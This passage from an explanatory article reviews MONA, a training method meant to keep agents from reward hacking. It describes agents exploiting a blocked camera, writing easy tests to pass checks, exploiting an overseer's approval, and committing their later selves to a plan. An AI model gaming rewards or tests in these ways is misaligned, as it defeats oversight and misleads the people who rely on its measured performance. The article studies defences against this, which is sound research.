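Forecasts can cause the same problem if the forecaster is better informed than the overseer. Suppose the overseer consults a prediction market, where traders bet on whether a plan will earn a high reward. Traders might notice that an action sets up an exploit and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without understanding why it would earn that reward. The safest and most restrictive option in the paper is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. For many cases, the paper recommends a compromise in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be, given that the agent will continue the task, but does not see what the agent does next.

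Real overseers will be less reliable than the exact calculation in the gridworld. Heath therefore trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never exploited the blocked camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to exploit the camera. The result does not yet show whether a learned overseer can keep the agent both safe and useful.

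In the comments on the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader worried that an agent trained this way would learn to impress its overseer without getting anything done. One of the three replied that a computer-using agent might sometimes click the wrong link when booking a restaurant, but that the overseer would see the history and approve a correction at the next step. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This would prevent many simple mistakes without basing approval on later outcomes.

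### The cost of ignoring outcomes

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained on the full outcome, because it does not maximize that reward. When the measure is accurate, lower reward means worse performance. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. *MONA* therefore recommends the method for tasks where people cannot trust their measure of success, and advises against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which it considers better monitoring sufficient.

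*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar view. It warns that a naive version of short-sighted training could produce agents that cannot plan far ahead, and that a very capable agent could still exploit an overseer's approval. But it predicts that this training would give agents much less opportunity to exploit a badly specified reward.

Other researchers are making it easier for training to reward early steps for later success. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that better estimates how much each step contributed to the final outcome. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for a whole episode with credit for individual steps. It reports higher average success rates than competing methods in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online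 shop. Both methods base each step's credit on the outcome, so training can still reinforce an early action for leading to a later reward. In the test-writing experiment, ordinary training also gave a separate reward at each step, and this did not prevent the exploit.

MONA's protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the model wrote its tests and its code in a single response, one decision would receive both rewards, and MONA would no longer discourage easy tests. Shorter steps give more protection but require the overseer to judge more of them. The paper suggests making each step small enough that the agent could not do unacceptable harm within it.

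### How the incentive could return

An agent may still carry out a plan after the reward for it is removed, because an early step may look good to the overseer for other reasons and also happen to make an exploit possible. A shorter horizon does not always lower the total reward. In one small example in *MONA*, an agent that considers one step happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that considers two steps gets −91.

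A model may also have goals that its training was not meant to produce. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own future and uses a single action to commit its later selves to a plan. MONA would not reward this, but it might still favour models that reason this way, because such models are useful in other respects.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest another route, through selection among models. Suppose a developer trained many models with MONA and repeatedly copied those with the highest total reward. In the test-writing example, a model that happened to write easy tests would score 1.1 and one that wrote thorough tests 0.8, so selection would favour easy tests even though no model received credit for them at the first step. The developer could avoid this by selecting for performance on separate tests, provided those tests were reliable. Neither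 study combined MONA with selection on total reward. In the language-model experiments, the MONA researchers chose training settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to maximize a particular score, so there was little selection of this kind.
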